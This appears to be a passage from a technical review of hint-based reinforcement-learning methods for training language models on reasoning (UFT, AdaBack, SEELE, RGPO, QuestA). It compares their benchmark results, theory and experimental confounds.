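| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 13.4 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 9.9 | 17.9 |
| | MATH | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| | Knights and Knaves | 3.7 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Countdown | 14.7 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| | MATH | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| | Knights and Knaves | 6.1 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

Over these tests and six other mathematics sets, UFT beat plain RL by about six points on the two smaller Qwen models and trailed it by 1.2 points on the largest, which has 3 billion parameters. This fits the purpose of hints, which is to help a model explore. The largest model finds enough correct answers by itself, so it gains little from that help.

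With supervised training before RL, that model averaged 17.3%, about the same as before any training, while plain RL reached 32.2%. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to overfitting. UFT reached 30.9% although it imitated the same solutions, which suggests that a light imitation term on a shrinking hint avoids most of the harm.

The Llama results are harder to interpret. On the 3-billion-parameter model, UFT averaged 3.7%, behind R3, supervised training alone, and supervised training followed by RL. The only method it beat by a wide margin was plain RL, which scored 0.01%.

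Huang and colleagues tested UFT on a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 46,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, UFT scored 44.2%, plain RL 45.5%, supervised training followed by RL 48.2%, and their own method, Prefix-RFT, 51.8%. They had less reason to tune UFT than Prefix-RFT. DeepSeek-R1's solutions are also very long, so if the researchers kept the five-sentence limit, the hints would have covered only a tiny part of each solution. Still, this is the second case in which UFT did not beat plain RL on a model that plain RL already trains well.

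### Exploration without the missing knowledge

Liu and colleagues tested the cosine schedule without imitation by removing the log-likelihood term. The resulting models did better than R3 but worse than models that had supervised training before RL. On Llama-3.2-1B, they also did worse than models that had only supervised training. With the imitation term, UFT matched supervised training followed by RL on the small models.

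Liu and colleagues conclude that hints make correct answers easier to find but are an inefficient way to teach the model anything new. The reward for a rollout shows little more than whether the answer was right, while a reference solution gives the model a target for every token. If the model lacks knowledge it needs to begin a solution, rewarding it for completing one from a hint does not teach it that knowledge.

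The results on Knights and Knaves puzzles show that a model can find rewards during training and still learn little. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on these puzzles, plain RL rarely produced a correct answer, while UFT produced some at every training step. Yet UFT averaged only 4.9% on the puzzles without a hint. That average covers three versions of the model, so the version trained on the puzzles can't have scored above 15%, even with the help of imitation.

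On the larger Llama model, plain RL scored zero on Countdown and on the logic puzzles, but R3, which never imitates the hint, reached 17.6% and 9.9%. Those scores equal or exceed UFT's, so for this model RL with hints was enough without imitation. The larger model either already had what the 1-billion-parameter model lacked or could learn it from rewards.

The missing knowledge may also include how to format an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0% on every test, including GSM8K, whose problems need only school arithmetic. A model of that size can probably solve some of them, so it may have failed to give its answers in the required form. Imitating a few solutions would fix that quickly. If this explains much of the gain, the ablation shows that imitation is good at teaching a format, but is weaker evidence that it teaches mathematics.

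The comparison also omits imitation with R3's uniform hint lengths, so it does not test whether shortening the hints still helps when the model is trained to imitate them.

### From exponential to polynomial search

Liu and colleagues also prove that hints can keep the exploration needed to find a solution from growing exponentially with the solution's length. They treat a problem as a tree. At each step the model chooses one of $B$ next moves, and after $H$ moves it reaches a leaf and gets its reward. The tree has $B^H$ leaves.

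For any RL algorithm without hints, there is a problem on which it must try at least

$$\frac{B^H}{4}$$

leaves before it can succeed half the time in a single attempt. To see why, hide one correct leaf at random. Each failure rules out only one leaf and gives no clue to where the correct one is, so the algorithm has to search a fixed fraction of the tree. If K leaves are correct, the bound is K times smaller.

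For UFT, the paper's summary gives a cost of order $BH^5 \log B$. The theorem itself has a slightly larger expression,

$$O\!\left(\frac{B\,H^5\,(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}\right),$$

where Δ is the difference between the reward for a correct answer and the highest reward for a wrong one. In the experiments Δ is 0.9, because a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.

The O hides large constants. Suppose there are two moves at each step, as in the ten-step example, and the model starts out choosing between them evenly. Putting these values into the full theorem gives:

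| Steps in the solution | Leaves needed without hints, at least | Leaves that are enough for UFT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 50 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |

At ten steps the guarantee is useless, since the whole tree has only 1,024 leaves. It becomes better than the lower bound at 50 steps, and at 100 steps it is about a hundred trillion times better. UFT presumably needs far fewer attempts than the guarantee allows, but the theorem does not give an estimate of how many.

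The theorem supports R3 as much as UFT, because the proof depends on neither of UFT's changes to R3. The algorithm in the proof samples the hint length uniformly from 0 to H throughout training. This is R3's rule, which Liu and colleagues argue against, and they note that any distribution that gives every length some chance would also work. The proof does not need imitation either. It requires β to be small but sets no minimum, and it shows only that the imitation step does no harm.

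The proof relies on attempts being able to start from every point on the correct path. On average, at least one in every H+1 attempts starts from any given point, so the model regularly practises every move, including the last, where the right choice earns the reward at once. After T updates, the remaining error over all H moves is roughly proportional to $H^2/\sqrt{T}$, so bringing it below a fixed level takes a number of updates proportional to $H^4$. Each update tries about BH leaves, so the total number of leaves tried grows as $H^5$.

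Several of the proof's assumptions fail for real language models. The model in the proof stores separate numbers for each point in the tree, so learning a move at one point can't affect what it has learned at another, whereas a language model uses the same parameters everywhere and may forget earlier moves as it learns new ones. The algorithm also tries all B moves at every point it visits. If a move is a token, B can be 100,000 or more, while UFT's experiments used four rollouts per problem. For a solution of 100 tokens with that many choices, β would have to be below one millionth to meet the theorem's condition, which is less than a thousandth of the value used in the experiments.

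The most important limitation is that training and testing use the same tree. UFT is given the correct path through that tree, and a learner given that path could copy it without searching. The theorem shows that a known solution makes search easy, but not that the model can then solve a new problem, which is the purpose of training.

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real model by analysing a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained with hints that shrink one step at a time. With d options at each of k steps, training without hints or other easier stages takes at least about $d^{2k+2}$ samples, and shrinking hints reduce this to about $(k+1)d^2$. In a simulation where the network had to find which three of eight bits determined the answer, it needed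 76 samples with shrinking hints and about 1.6 million without hints or other easier stages. However, only one part of the network learns, and the network can already carry out each step once it has chosen the right input.

The result also depends on difficulty rising gradually, with no stage much harder than the others. Bu and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the untrained model gives similar probability to every option. In real solutions, difficulty often changes abruptly. *KnowRL* (2026) revealed between 0% and 90% of the solution to each of 100 problems from QuestA's training data. On most of them, accuracy jumped once the hint included a key segment, as it did on the five hard problems that Setlur and colleagues tried.

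UFT's schedule can't adjust to such jumps, because at any step it uses the same p for every problem. At step 150, 81% of hints on a five-sentence solution include the second sentence and 3% include the fifth. The model is therefore usually given the key idea if it is in the second sentence, but nearly always has to find it alone if it is in the fifth, whether or not it is ready to.

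## AdaBack: setting hint length for each problem by its success rate

AdaBack, short for adaptive backtracking, gives each problem its own hint length. If the model does well on a problem, it sees less of the solution next time, and if it does badly, it sees more. Amani and colleagues, who published the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, wanted to avoid setting a schedule in advance, as UFT does, or cutting solutions into steps, as R3 requires.

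### The update rule

For each problem, AdaBack stores a lower and an upper limit on the hint ratio ρ. They start at 0 and 1. When the problem comes up, the algorithm draws ρ at random between the limits and shows that fraction of the solution's tokens. The model writes eight continuations. AdaBack then compares their average reward r with a threshold τ, normally 0.5, and changes the limits:

$$\begin{aligned} r < \tau: &\quad \rho_{\min} \leftarrow \rho \\ r \ge \tau: &\quad \rho_{\max} \leftarrow \rho, \quad \rho_{\min} \leftarrow 0 \end{aligned}$$

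After a success, the hint just shown becomes the new maximum and the minimum returns to zero. After a failure, the hint just shown becomes the new minimum. An invented problem with a 200-token solution might go like this:

| Epoch | Limits before | Hint ratio drawn | Tokens shown | Correct out of 8 | Limits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 124 | 6 | 0 to 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.62 | 0.20 | 40 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.62 |
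| 3 | 0.20 to 0.62 | 0.45 | 90 | 2 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.50 | 100 | 5 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.30 | 60 | 4 | 0 to 0.30 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.24 | 48 | 1 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.28 | 56 | 0 | 0.28 to 0.30 |

AdaBack runs a noisy binary search for the shortest hint that still lets the model succeed half the time. The hint length changes in jumps, whereas in the ten-step example the model had to write only one more step at a time. Between the first two epochs, the hint falls from 124 tokens to 40, so the model has to write 84 more tokens. When the model then fails, the hint lengthens toward a length that has worked before.

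But they can't push it past that length. In the last row, the model has got worse at the problem, perhaps because training on other problems made it forget something. It may now need 45% of the solution, but it will never again get more than 30%, because no rule in the paper or its appendix raises the upper limit. The model can recover on this problem only if training on other problems improves it enough.

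A lucky group of attempts also has a lasting effect. If the model's true success rate with some hint is 20%, it still gets at least four of eight attempts right about 6% of the time, and the limit then drops permanently.

For a problem with no history, AdaBack sets the hint length from running averages of the limits on other problems, so a problem that first appears late in training starts with a hint suited to the model's current level. If new problems also keep those averages as their own limits, a hard problem that arrives when the average upper limit is 0.4 can never get more than 40% of its solution. Amani and colleagues see a related weakness in large datasets, where most problems come up so seldom that their hint lengths depend almost entirely on the averages. They suggest borrowing the hint length from similar problems instead. Backward Hint Annealing, a later method, adjusts hints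 for whole groups of problems.

The other rule sets ρ to zero in 10% of draws. Without it, the model rarely practised hard problems without a hint, and training converged more slowly. The paper doesn't specify whether these draws also change the limits. If they do, a single good group without a hint sets the upper limit to zero and ends the hints for that problem.

### A task that rewards learning backward

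To test whether this schedule can teach something that imitation and plain RL cannot, Amani and colleagues invented a task called chain-of-parities. The model reads 16 random bits, $X_1$ to $X_{16}$, and writes 16 pairs of bits, $Y_1 Z_1$ to $Y_{16} Z_{16}$. It may choose each Y freely, but each Z must satisfy

$$Z_i = Z_{i-1} \oplus Y_i \oplus X_i, \qquad Z_0 = 0,$$

where ⊕ means that the result is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is called their parity. If the input begins 1, 0, 1 and the model chooses 0, 1, 1 for the Ys, the correct Zs are 1, 0, 0.

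A 32-bit answer has 2³² possible values. The Ys can take any values, so 2¹⁶ of these answers are correct, and a random answer in the right format succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. The task is equivalent to the ten-step example with sixteen steps instead of ten and a 50% chance of success at each.

Imitating solved examples is of limited help here. If a bit is the parity of three others, knowing any one or two of the three gives no information about it, so a model has to pick out all three at once from everything that came before. Amani and colleagues cite theory that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as the square of the input length for a parity of three bits, but only roughly in proportion to the length for a parity of two.

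Practising the last pair on its own reduces the three-bit problem to a two-bit one. With the first fifteen pairs shown, the model writes only $Y_{16}$ and $Z_{16}$, and a guess is right half the time. Some attempts choose 0 for $Y_{16}$ and others choose 1. The correct $Z_{16}$ differs between the two although everything else is the same, so the model can learn from the rewards that $Z_{16}$ depends on $Y_{16}$. It then has only $X_{16}$ and $Z_{15}$ left to find. A reference solution contains just one of the two correct pairs, so a model that imitates it never sees both.

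Once the model can write the last pair, AdaBack hides pair 15 as well. The reward now depends only on pair 15, and the model can learn it from the same contrast. If the model had not already learned the last pair, a correct pair 15 would earn the reward only half the time, and the contrast would be much harder to detect. The same argument applies to each earlier pair.

Amani and colleagues describe this argument as simplified, because the difficulty of learning a parity depends on the network. The argument also assumes that every step has two correct versions that differ in an informative way, which may not be true of steps in a mathematical solution.

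Llama-3.2-1B first trained on 1,024 solved examples to learn the format. In the RL stage, a fully correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer of the right length earned 0.1. AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations. Plain RL stayed at a reward of 0.1, so the model had learned only the format. R3 reached an average reward of 0.8 on test problems after more than 16,000 iterations.

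R3 drew its starting points evenly from the whole solution, so at any moment most hints left the model either too much to write or only pairs it already knew. At the start of training, about a fifth of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. A schedule that always chose a useful hint could therefore be about five times as fast, but the difference was more than twentyfold, so much of it remains unexplained. The order of practice may explain some of the rest, because R3 has the model practise early pairs before it has mastered the later ones, and a correct early pair therefore often earns no reward.

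### Results on mathematics problems

Amani and colleagues then trained Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on real problems. DeepScaleR is a collection of problems harder than those in MATH. They also made two variants of GSM8K. In Base-7, all the numbers are written in base 7, which the models have rarely if ever seen. Tensor-2 joins two problems and their solutions into one to make the reasoning longer. Scores are the percentage of problems answered correctly without a hint, and a dash marks an unreported combination.

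| Dataset | Model | Plain RL | R3 | AdaBack | SFT, then plain RL | SFT, then AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1B | 7.9 | 41.5 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 43.2 |
| | 3B | 63.7 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| MATH | 1B | 6.4 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| | 3B | 15.0 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 1B | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| | 3B | 6.6 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| Base-7 | 1B | 4.8 | – | 18.4 | 14.4 | 24.5 |
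| | 3B | 4.9 | – | 43.9 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| Tensor-2 | 1B | 0.0 | – | 8.5 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| | 3B | 0.0 | – | 49.2 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

AdaBack's largest gains are over plain RL without supervised training, but that method doesn't use reference solutions. It also has to discover unfamiliar answer formats on its own, which probably explains some of its zero scores on Tensor-2. Supervised training followed by plain RL is a fairer baseline because it uses the same solutions as AdaBack. AdaBack without supervised training beats this baseline in nine of the ten comparisons, by two points on average. Adding supervised training before AdaBack raises the average lead to 3.3 points, although the 3-billion-parameter model then does slightly worse than the baseline on GSM8K and Tensor-2.

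The GSM8K results seem to conflict with those of Havrilla and colleagues, whose backtracking method also adjusted hints for each problem but brought no gain. The conflict shrinks as the model grows. After supervised training, AdaBack scores 6.5 points higher than plain RL with the smaller Llama model and 2 points lower with the larger one, and Havrilla's model was larger still. Amani and colleagues also trained for at least 10,000 iterations in most runs, long enough for hints to shrink substantially.

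R3 scored higher than AdaBack on GSM8K with both models. Amani and colleagues suggest that this is because each line of a GSM8K solution is one step, so R3 can cut between steps while AdaBack may cut in the middle of an equation. MATH and DeepScaleR solutions aren't divided this neatly, and their lengths vary more, which should favour a method that treats each problem separately. AdaBack scored clearly higher on DeepScaleR with the smaller model, 9.0 to 6.6, but several other differences are around a point or less. Amani and colleagues describe R3's lead on GSM8K as small compared with the usual variation between RL runs, and the same caution applies to AdaBack's narrower leads.

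With the smaller model on GSM8K, AdaBack also had a higher pass@k than plain RL, including at large k. The gap was largest without supervised training. Amani and colleagues interpret this as evidence against the view that RL only makes a model's existing solutions more likely. However, the plain RL model in that comparison scored just 7.9% and had learned from no reference solutions, so it was easy to beat at any k.

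### When plain RL is enough

AdaBack did not improve results with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (a model further trained to follow instructions) on MATH, or with either version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. In these runs, models trained with plain RL solved nearly all the training problems within a few hundred iterations. Amani and colleagues suspect that the models had already been trained on much of the material before RL began.

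The update rule makes this outcome predictable. If the model solves a problem at least half the time without a hint, nearly every draw counts as a success, so the upper limit quickly falls toward zero and AdaBack becomes plain RL.

AdaBack's only important setting, the threshold, had little lasting effect when Amani and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 on GSM8K, using the smaller Llama model after supervised training. At 0.8 and 0.9, the model received longer hints early on and scored slightly lower on the test for a while, but after about 12,000 iterations the runs were almost indistinguishable.

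### SEELE: holding accuracy at one half

AdaBack adjusts a problem's hint length only when the problem next comes up. SEELE, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) present in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, makes several adjustments each time a problem comes up, aiming to keep the model's accuracy on every hinted problem at 50%.

They chose that target with a calculation. If a is the model's accuracy on a problem and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, one training step can lower the loss on that problem by at most about

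$$\frac{a(1-a)}{2\beta}.$$

The expression is largest at an accuracy of a = 0.5 and about a third as large at a = 0.1 or a = 0.9. Bay and Yearick's multiplier also peaks when half the rollouts succeed. The expression is only an upper bound on how much a step could achieve, so it does not predict the actual amount.

SEELE splits its 32 rollouts per problem into four rounds of eight. On the first visit, round one shows everything except the last step. After each round, the algorithm fits a curve to the accuracies it has seen so far at each hint ratio p:

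$$f(p) = b + \frac{1-b}{1+e^{-k(p+\mu)}}$$

The curve comes from item response theory, which relates a test-taker's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly. Here b is the accuracy the model would have without useful help, k sets how steeply accuracy rises with the hint, and μ sets where the rise occurs. With b = 0, k = 10 and μ = −0.4, for example, accuracy is 2% without a hint and 50% with two-fifths of the solution shown, so the next round would use a hint ratio of 0.4. After the last round, SEELE saves its estimate as the starting point for the next visit to the problem. The hint can therefore grow again if the model gets worse, whereas AdaBack's upper limit prevents this. Like UFT, SEELE trains the model to imitate the hint, with a small weight.

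The control worked well on average, with accuracy very close to 50% by the third and fourth rounds. But the average may still include problems like those Setlur and colleagues tried, where accuracy jumps once the hint reveals a key idea and perhaps no hint length gives 50%. SEELE compares all 32 rollouts with one another, regardless of their hints. If every attempt succeeds in a round that reveals the idea and every attempt fails in a round that doesn't, the combined rewards look ideally mixed. Training then reinforces all the continuations from the first round and penalizes all those from the second, without distinguishing better continuations from worse ones within either round.

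Li and colleagues trained the two smaller models in this table on 22,000 problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had failed to solve. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | SFT only | Plain RL | Prefix-RFT | UFT | SEELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.8 | 24.2 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 30.4 | 35.9 | 40.5 | 42.2 |

SEELE beat UFT, the best of the earlier methods, by 3.8 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger. The paper's abstract gives an average lead of 3.6, which does not match these figures.

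UFT trailed plain RL on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in Liu and colleagues' own experiments, but here it leads by ten points. The most obvious difference is the training problems. In Li and colleagues' experiment they were far too hard for the model, so plain RL had few successes to learn from.

The most informative ablation varied the target accuracy between 25% and 75% on the smaller model. A target of 50% worked best, and performance declined gradually above and below that. This seems at odds with AdaBack, whose threshold made little difference. Training length could explain the discrepancy, since Li and colleagues trained for 400 steps, or about five passes through the data, while Amani and colleagues ran their threshold test for thousands of iterations on easier problems. A well-chosen difficulty may mainly speed up learning, in which case its benefit would fade with enough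 training.

In another test, SEELE used 16 rollouts per problem instead of 32 and still averaged 32.3% on the smaller model, ahead of UFT's 30.4% with 32. The improvement therefore does not depend on sampling many rollouts. Neither test shows how well the model learns to start a solution by itself. SEELE's rule does not require practice without a hint, and if a problem stays hard, the hint has to remain to hold accuracy at 50%.

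### RGPO: help only after failure

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, begin with no hints at all. Their method, RGPO, makes one ordinary pass through the training data and then gives hints only on problems where the model has failed. It divides each reference solution into N parts of equal length. If g is the number of parts it currently shows for a problem, the rule after each pass is

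$$g \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(g+1,\,N) & \text{if every unhinted attempt failed} \\ \max(g-1,\,0) & \text{if at least one succeeded.} \end{cases}$$

AdaBack and SEELE adjust the hint according to how well the model does with it. RGPO adjusts it using only attempts made without a hint, which it samples throughout training. With four such attempts per problem, hints tend to shrink once the model's success rate without hints passes about 16%.

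RGPO also differs in what it trains on. When a problem has a hint, the model makes four more attempts from a prompt containing the partial solution, the model's earlier answer and that answer's score. If one of these attempts scores higher than every unhinted attempt, RGPO trains the model to write that whole answer from the original question alone. This trains the model directly on the opening of a solution, which suffix-only updates leave out while the hint covers it. The model wrote the answer itself, though some of the ideas came from the hint. The RL update uses only unhinted attempts.

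Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics. RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 19.7% for plain RL and 21.8% for HINT, the strongest other method they tested. HINT also guides the model after failed attempts. On three tests of science and general knowledge, RGPO averaged 32.2%, against 28.3% for plain RL and 29.9% for HINT. They stopped after three passes because RGPO was already ahead, whereas the published HINT recipe uses ten, so the comparison doesn't control for training length. The scores also can't be compared with SEELE's, because the same model scores 39.8% on MATH-500 before any training in Phan and colleagues' results and 29.0% in Li and colleagues'.

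With only three passes, the schedule is coarse. The algorithm as described has one more pass than parts, so each solution would be split into two parts. If the model failed a problem twice, the third pass would include the whole solution, up to 512 tokens. Phan and colleagues report that in one run, about 20% of problems had a hint in the second pass and 15% in the third.

Their clearest ablations come from a simulation. Each hard problem in it includes four difficult decisions with 16 options apiece and one correct choice, so a random guess gets all four right once in 65,536 attempts, the same odds as chain-of-parities. The model can also skip the reasoning and guess among 100 final answers. For three of the eight types of difficult decision, the reference solution is always wrong. The table gives accuracy on new hard problems without hints, after three passes:

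| Training method | Accuracy on new hard problems |
|---|---|
| Plain RL | 0.0% |
| RL on hinted attempts, adaptive hints | 0.4% |
| Plain RL plus imitation of the reference | 12.8% |
| RGPO, keeping wrong hinted answers too | 12.8% |
| RGPO, always showing the full solution | 1.0% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

The adaptive schedule alone helped very little in this short run, with RL on hinted attempts reaching only 0.4%. The gain appeared only when the model also trained on its correct hinted answers as responses to the unhinted question. Filtering out wrong answers mattered because the reference was sometimes wrong.

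The schedule was still necessary. When RGPO's model always saw the full solution, including the final answer, it learned to give the answers to many training problems without learning the decisions behind them. It scored 71% on the hard training problems but 1% on new ones, which is chance level.

RGPO needed only about seven accepted answers per run. This was enough because the simulated problems share the same few types of decision, so learning one immediately helps with every problem that contains it. Real mathematics problems overlap much less neatly.

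Phan and colleagues did not run the same set of ablations on a language model, but they did compare RGPO with ordinary RL that always shows the full solution. They used MM-Math, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Given a correct hint at test time, the model trained with full solutions scored 95.2% and the RGPO model scored 93.8%. Without a hint, the full-solution model scored 33.6% and the RGPO model scored 38.4%. The full-solution model had learned somewhat more about using hints and less about solving problems, which is the pattern hint reliance would produce. But the two methods differ in their training targets as well as their schedules, so the adaptive schedule may not have caused the difference.

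Parts of the second prompt other than the partial solution may also be useful. On puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, RGPO scored 40.0% with solution traces from a solver and 36.7% with only a checker's comments on the errors in the previous attempt. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had 30 puzzles, so the two versions would differ by one puzzle.

RGPO's filter checks only the reward, so it can pass bad reasoning. In one example from the paper, the model is asked to find the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. Its second attempt gives the correct answer, 36, but relies on perfect numbers, which are irrelevant to the question, and never checks the smaller squares. RGPO's rule still trains the model to imitate this response.

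## QuestA: cutting the hint from half to a quarter of the solution

QuestA uses the same hint schedule for every training problem, so it doesn't need to track problems individually. It shows the first half of each solution for 100 steps, then the first quarter for another 1,900. Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind SEELE, presented the method at ICLR in 2026. In separate runs, they also trained the same model without hints and with half the solution shown throughout, so their results provide evidence on both whether hints help and whether shortening them helps.

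### Problems that were hard for a weaker model

The researchers started from OpenR1-Math-220K, a collection of about 220,000 problems with solutions by the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They had a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, attempt each problem eight times and kept the 26,041 problems that it solved at most once. They then trained a stronger model of the same size, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, on these problems.

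Many of these problems turned out to be fairly easy for the stronger model. Before training, it also made eight attempts at each one, with different amounts of the solution in the prompt. Grouping the paper's counts gives:

| Solution shown | Never solved | Solved 1–4 times | Solved 5–7 times | Solved 8 times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,812 | 7,921 | 7,917 | 6,391 | 57% |
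| 10% | 3,589 | 7,702 | 8,244 | 6,506 | 58% |
| 25% | 3,155 | 7,498 | 8,229 | 7,159 | 61% |
| 50% | 143 | 1,710 | 6,447 | 17,741 | 90% |

Without a hint, the model failed all eight attempts on only 15% of the problems. Showing a quarter of the solution barely changed that share, while showing half made most of the problems trivial.

A second filter therefore removes problems that the hint has made too easy. The model attempts each hinted problem eight times, and only problems with four or fewer correct answers stay in the training set. Li and colleagues repeat this filter when they shorten the hint. Judging by the counts above, it would leave 1,853 problems with half the solution shown and 10,653 with a quarter. The second number should be somewhat lower, because the model has already trained for 100 steps by then, and the paper reports a final pool of no more than 10,000.

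The filtered problems are hard, but the starting model can solve most of them at least occasionally. *KnowRL* tested the same model on QuestA's data without hints, and the model answered 22.4% correctly.

### What half a solution gives away

Each DeepSeek-R1 solution consists of a long chain of thought, in which the model works on the problem, and a shorter final solution that presents the result. QuestA takes its hints only from the final solution, so a 50% hint is the first half of that text, measured in tokens.

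The functional-equation problem mentioned earlier shows how much such a hint can reveal. A function f maps positive integers to positive integers. For every n, applying f to n a total of f(n) times must give n² divided by f(f(n)). The task is to find every possible value of f(1000).

Besides the two facts given earlier, that f undoes itself and leaves odd numbers alone, the hint includes the fact that f either leaves an even number alone or swaps it with another even number. So f(1000) must be even, and it remains to check that every positive even value can occur. For any positive even m, let f swap 1000 with m and leave every other number alone. If n is even, f(n) is also even, and applying f an even number of times gives back n, so both sides of the equation equal n. If n is odd, f(n) = n, so both sides again equal n. The answer is therefore every positive even integer.

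Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that f must have this form, and the hint gives this result without proof. The first few hundred words of a chain of thought would probably have revealed much less, since a model usually begins by trying small cases and ideas that may lead nowhere. A hint ratio of 50% can therefore provide very different amounts of help, depending on the text the hint is taken from.

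Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite choice. Its method also attaches the hint to the question, but takes it from the start of the chain of thought and shortens it according to

$$p_{\text{hint}} = p_{\text{initial}} \cdot e^{-\gamma\, t\, a_0},$$

where t is the training step, γ sets the speed and $a_0$ is the model's initial success rate on that problem. Hints disappear faster on problems the model could already solve fairly often. But if $a_0$ is zero, the exponent stays at zero and the hint never shrinks. Read literally, the formula keeps full-length hints on exactly the problems where every attempt initially failed.

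QuestA puts the hint in the question, so the rest of training can stay the same. Li and colleagues used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, each up to 24,000 tokens, and no KL penalty. They dropped groups in which the rollouts were all correct or all wrong, as *DAPO* does.

### No hints, constant hints and shortened hints

The main comparison uses five sets of competition problems. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American high-school examination, HMMT and BRUMO are 2025 university-run contests for school students, and OlympiadBench is a larger collection of olympiad problems. The model answered every problem 32 times without a hint. These scores are average percentages of correct answers:

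| Training | Steps | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT | OlympiadBench | BRUMO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 61.77 | 49.50 | 31.56 | 64.62 | 58.23 | 53.14 |
| RL without hints | 2,000 | 69.48 | 59.79 | 38.85 | 68.05 | 66.04 | 60.44 |
| 50% hints throughout | 2,000 | 67.18 | 59.38 | 39.17 | 69.41 | 66.15 | 60.26 |
| 50%, then 25% | 1,100 | 69.27 | 60.00 | 37.92 | 69.72 | 68.33 | 61.05 |
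| 50%, then 25% | 2,000 | 72.50 | 62.29 | 41.67 | 70.36 | 69.48 | 63.26 |

QuestA raised the average score by 10.12 points. Plain RL on the same data raised it by 7.30 points, or 72% of that gain, so the hints account for the remaining 2.82 points. The abstract reports improvements of 10 to 13 points on individual tests, but these are relative only to the starting model, and plain RL would have produced most of them without hints.

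Training with 50% hints throughout did no better than training without hints, as the 0.18-point difference is too small to mean anything. Only the run that moved to shorter hints beat plain RL, by 2.3 to 3.4 points on each of the five tests.

The shortened-hint run also learned faster. After 1,100 steps, its average was already slightly higher than plain RL's after 2,000. That lead came entirely from OlympiadBench and BRUMO, and the two models were within a point of each other on the other three tests. The step counts suggest that shortened hints saved nearly half the training compute. The true saving would be smaller if plain RL had levelled off well before step 2,000. It would be larger if the training code refills a batch whenever it discards a useless group, because plain RL would then have to generate more rollouts per step.

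QuestA's model gained another 2.2 points between steps 1,100 and 2,000, so it was still improving late in training. Plain RL may have been improving too. *JustRL* (2025) trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for 4,380 steps with plain RL and fixed settings, and its scores rose steadily for over 4,000 of them. A plain RL run of that length on QuestA's data would show whether training with hints produces a better model or only reaches the same performance sooner, which the 2,000-step comparison can't show.

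### What else differed between the runs

The constant-hint and shortened-hint runs trained on different numbers of problems, which seriously confounds the comparison between them. By the counts above, the second filter leaves 1,853 problems at a hint ratio of 50%. The constant-hint run used that set for all 2,000 steps, while the shortened-hint run switched to a set of up to 10,000 after 100 steps. If each batch contained 128 problems, the constant-hint run went through its small set about 138 times. The shortened-hint run went through the small set about seven times and the larger one at least 24 times.

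Training on five times as many problems would probably help even if the hints stayed the same length. The small set may also be of lower quality, because a problem that a capable model keeps failing when given half the solution is more likely than most to have a wrong reference answer.

The researchers report that the constant-hint model's entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token predictions are, began to fall after about 100 steps. They interpret this as growing overconfidence and say this is why they shortened the hint at that point. Entropy rose in the shortened-hint run. Hints that make problems too easy could cause the decline, but so could repeating a few problems many times. A run that kept 50% hints on the larger set of problems would help separate the two explanations.

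The comparison with plain RL is fairer, because Li and colleagues say that run used the same data and schedule, with the hint deleted from the prompt. Refiltering therefore should not have given QuestA more problems to learn from. It may still have favoured QuestA, because the filter selected problems by how the model did with a hint. In the first 100 steps, plain RL would have trained on problems that were difficult even with half the solution shown, and most groups of attempts at them might have contained no correct answer. Those steps were only 5% of the run, so this can't explain much by itself.

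QuestA's model spent 95% of its training at a constant hint ratio of 25%, but Li and colleagues do not report a run that used 25% hints from the start. If such a run also reached 63%, it would show that short hints work better than long ones and that shortening them during training is unnecessary.

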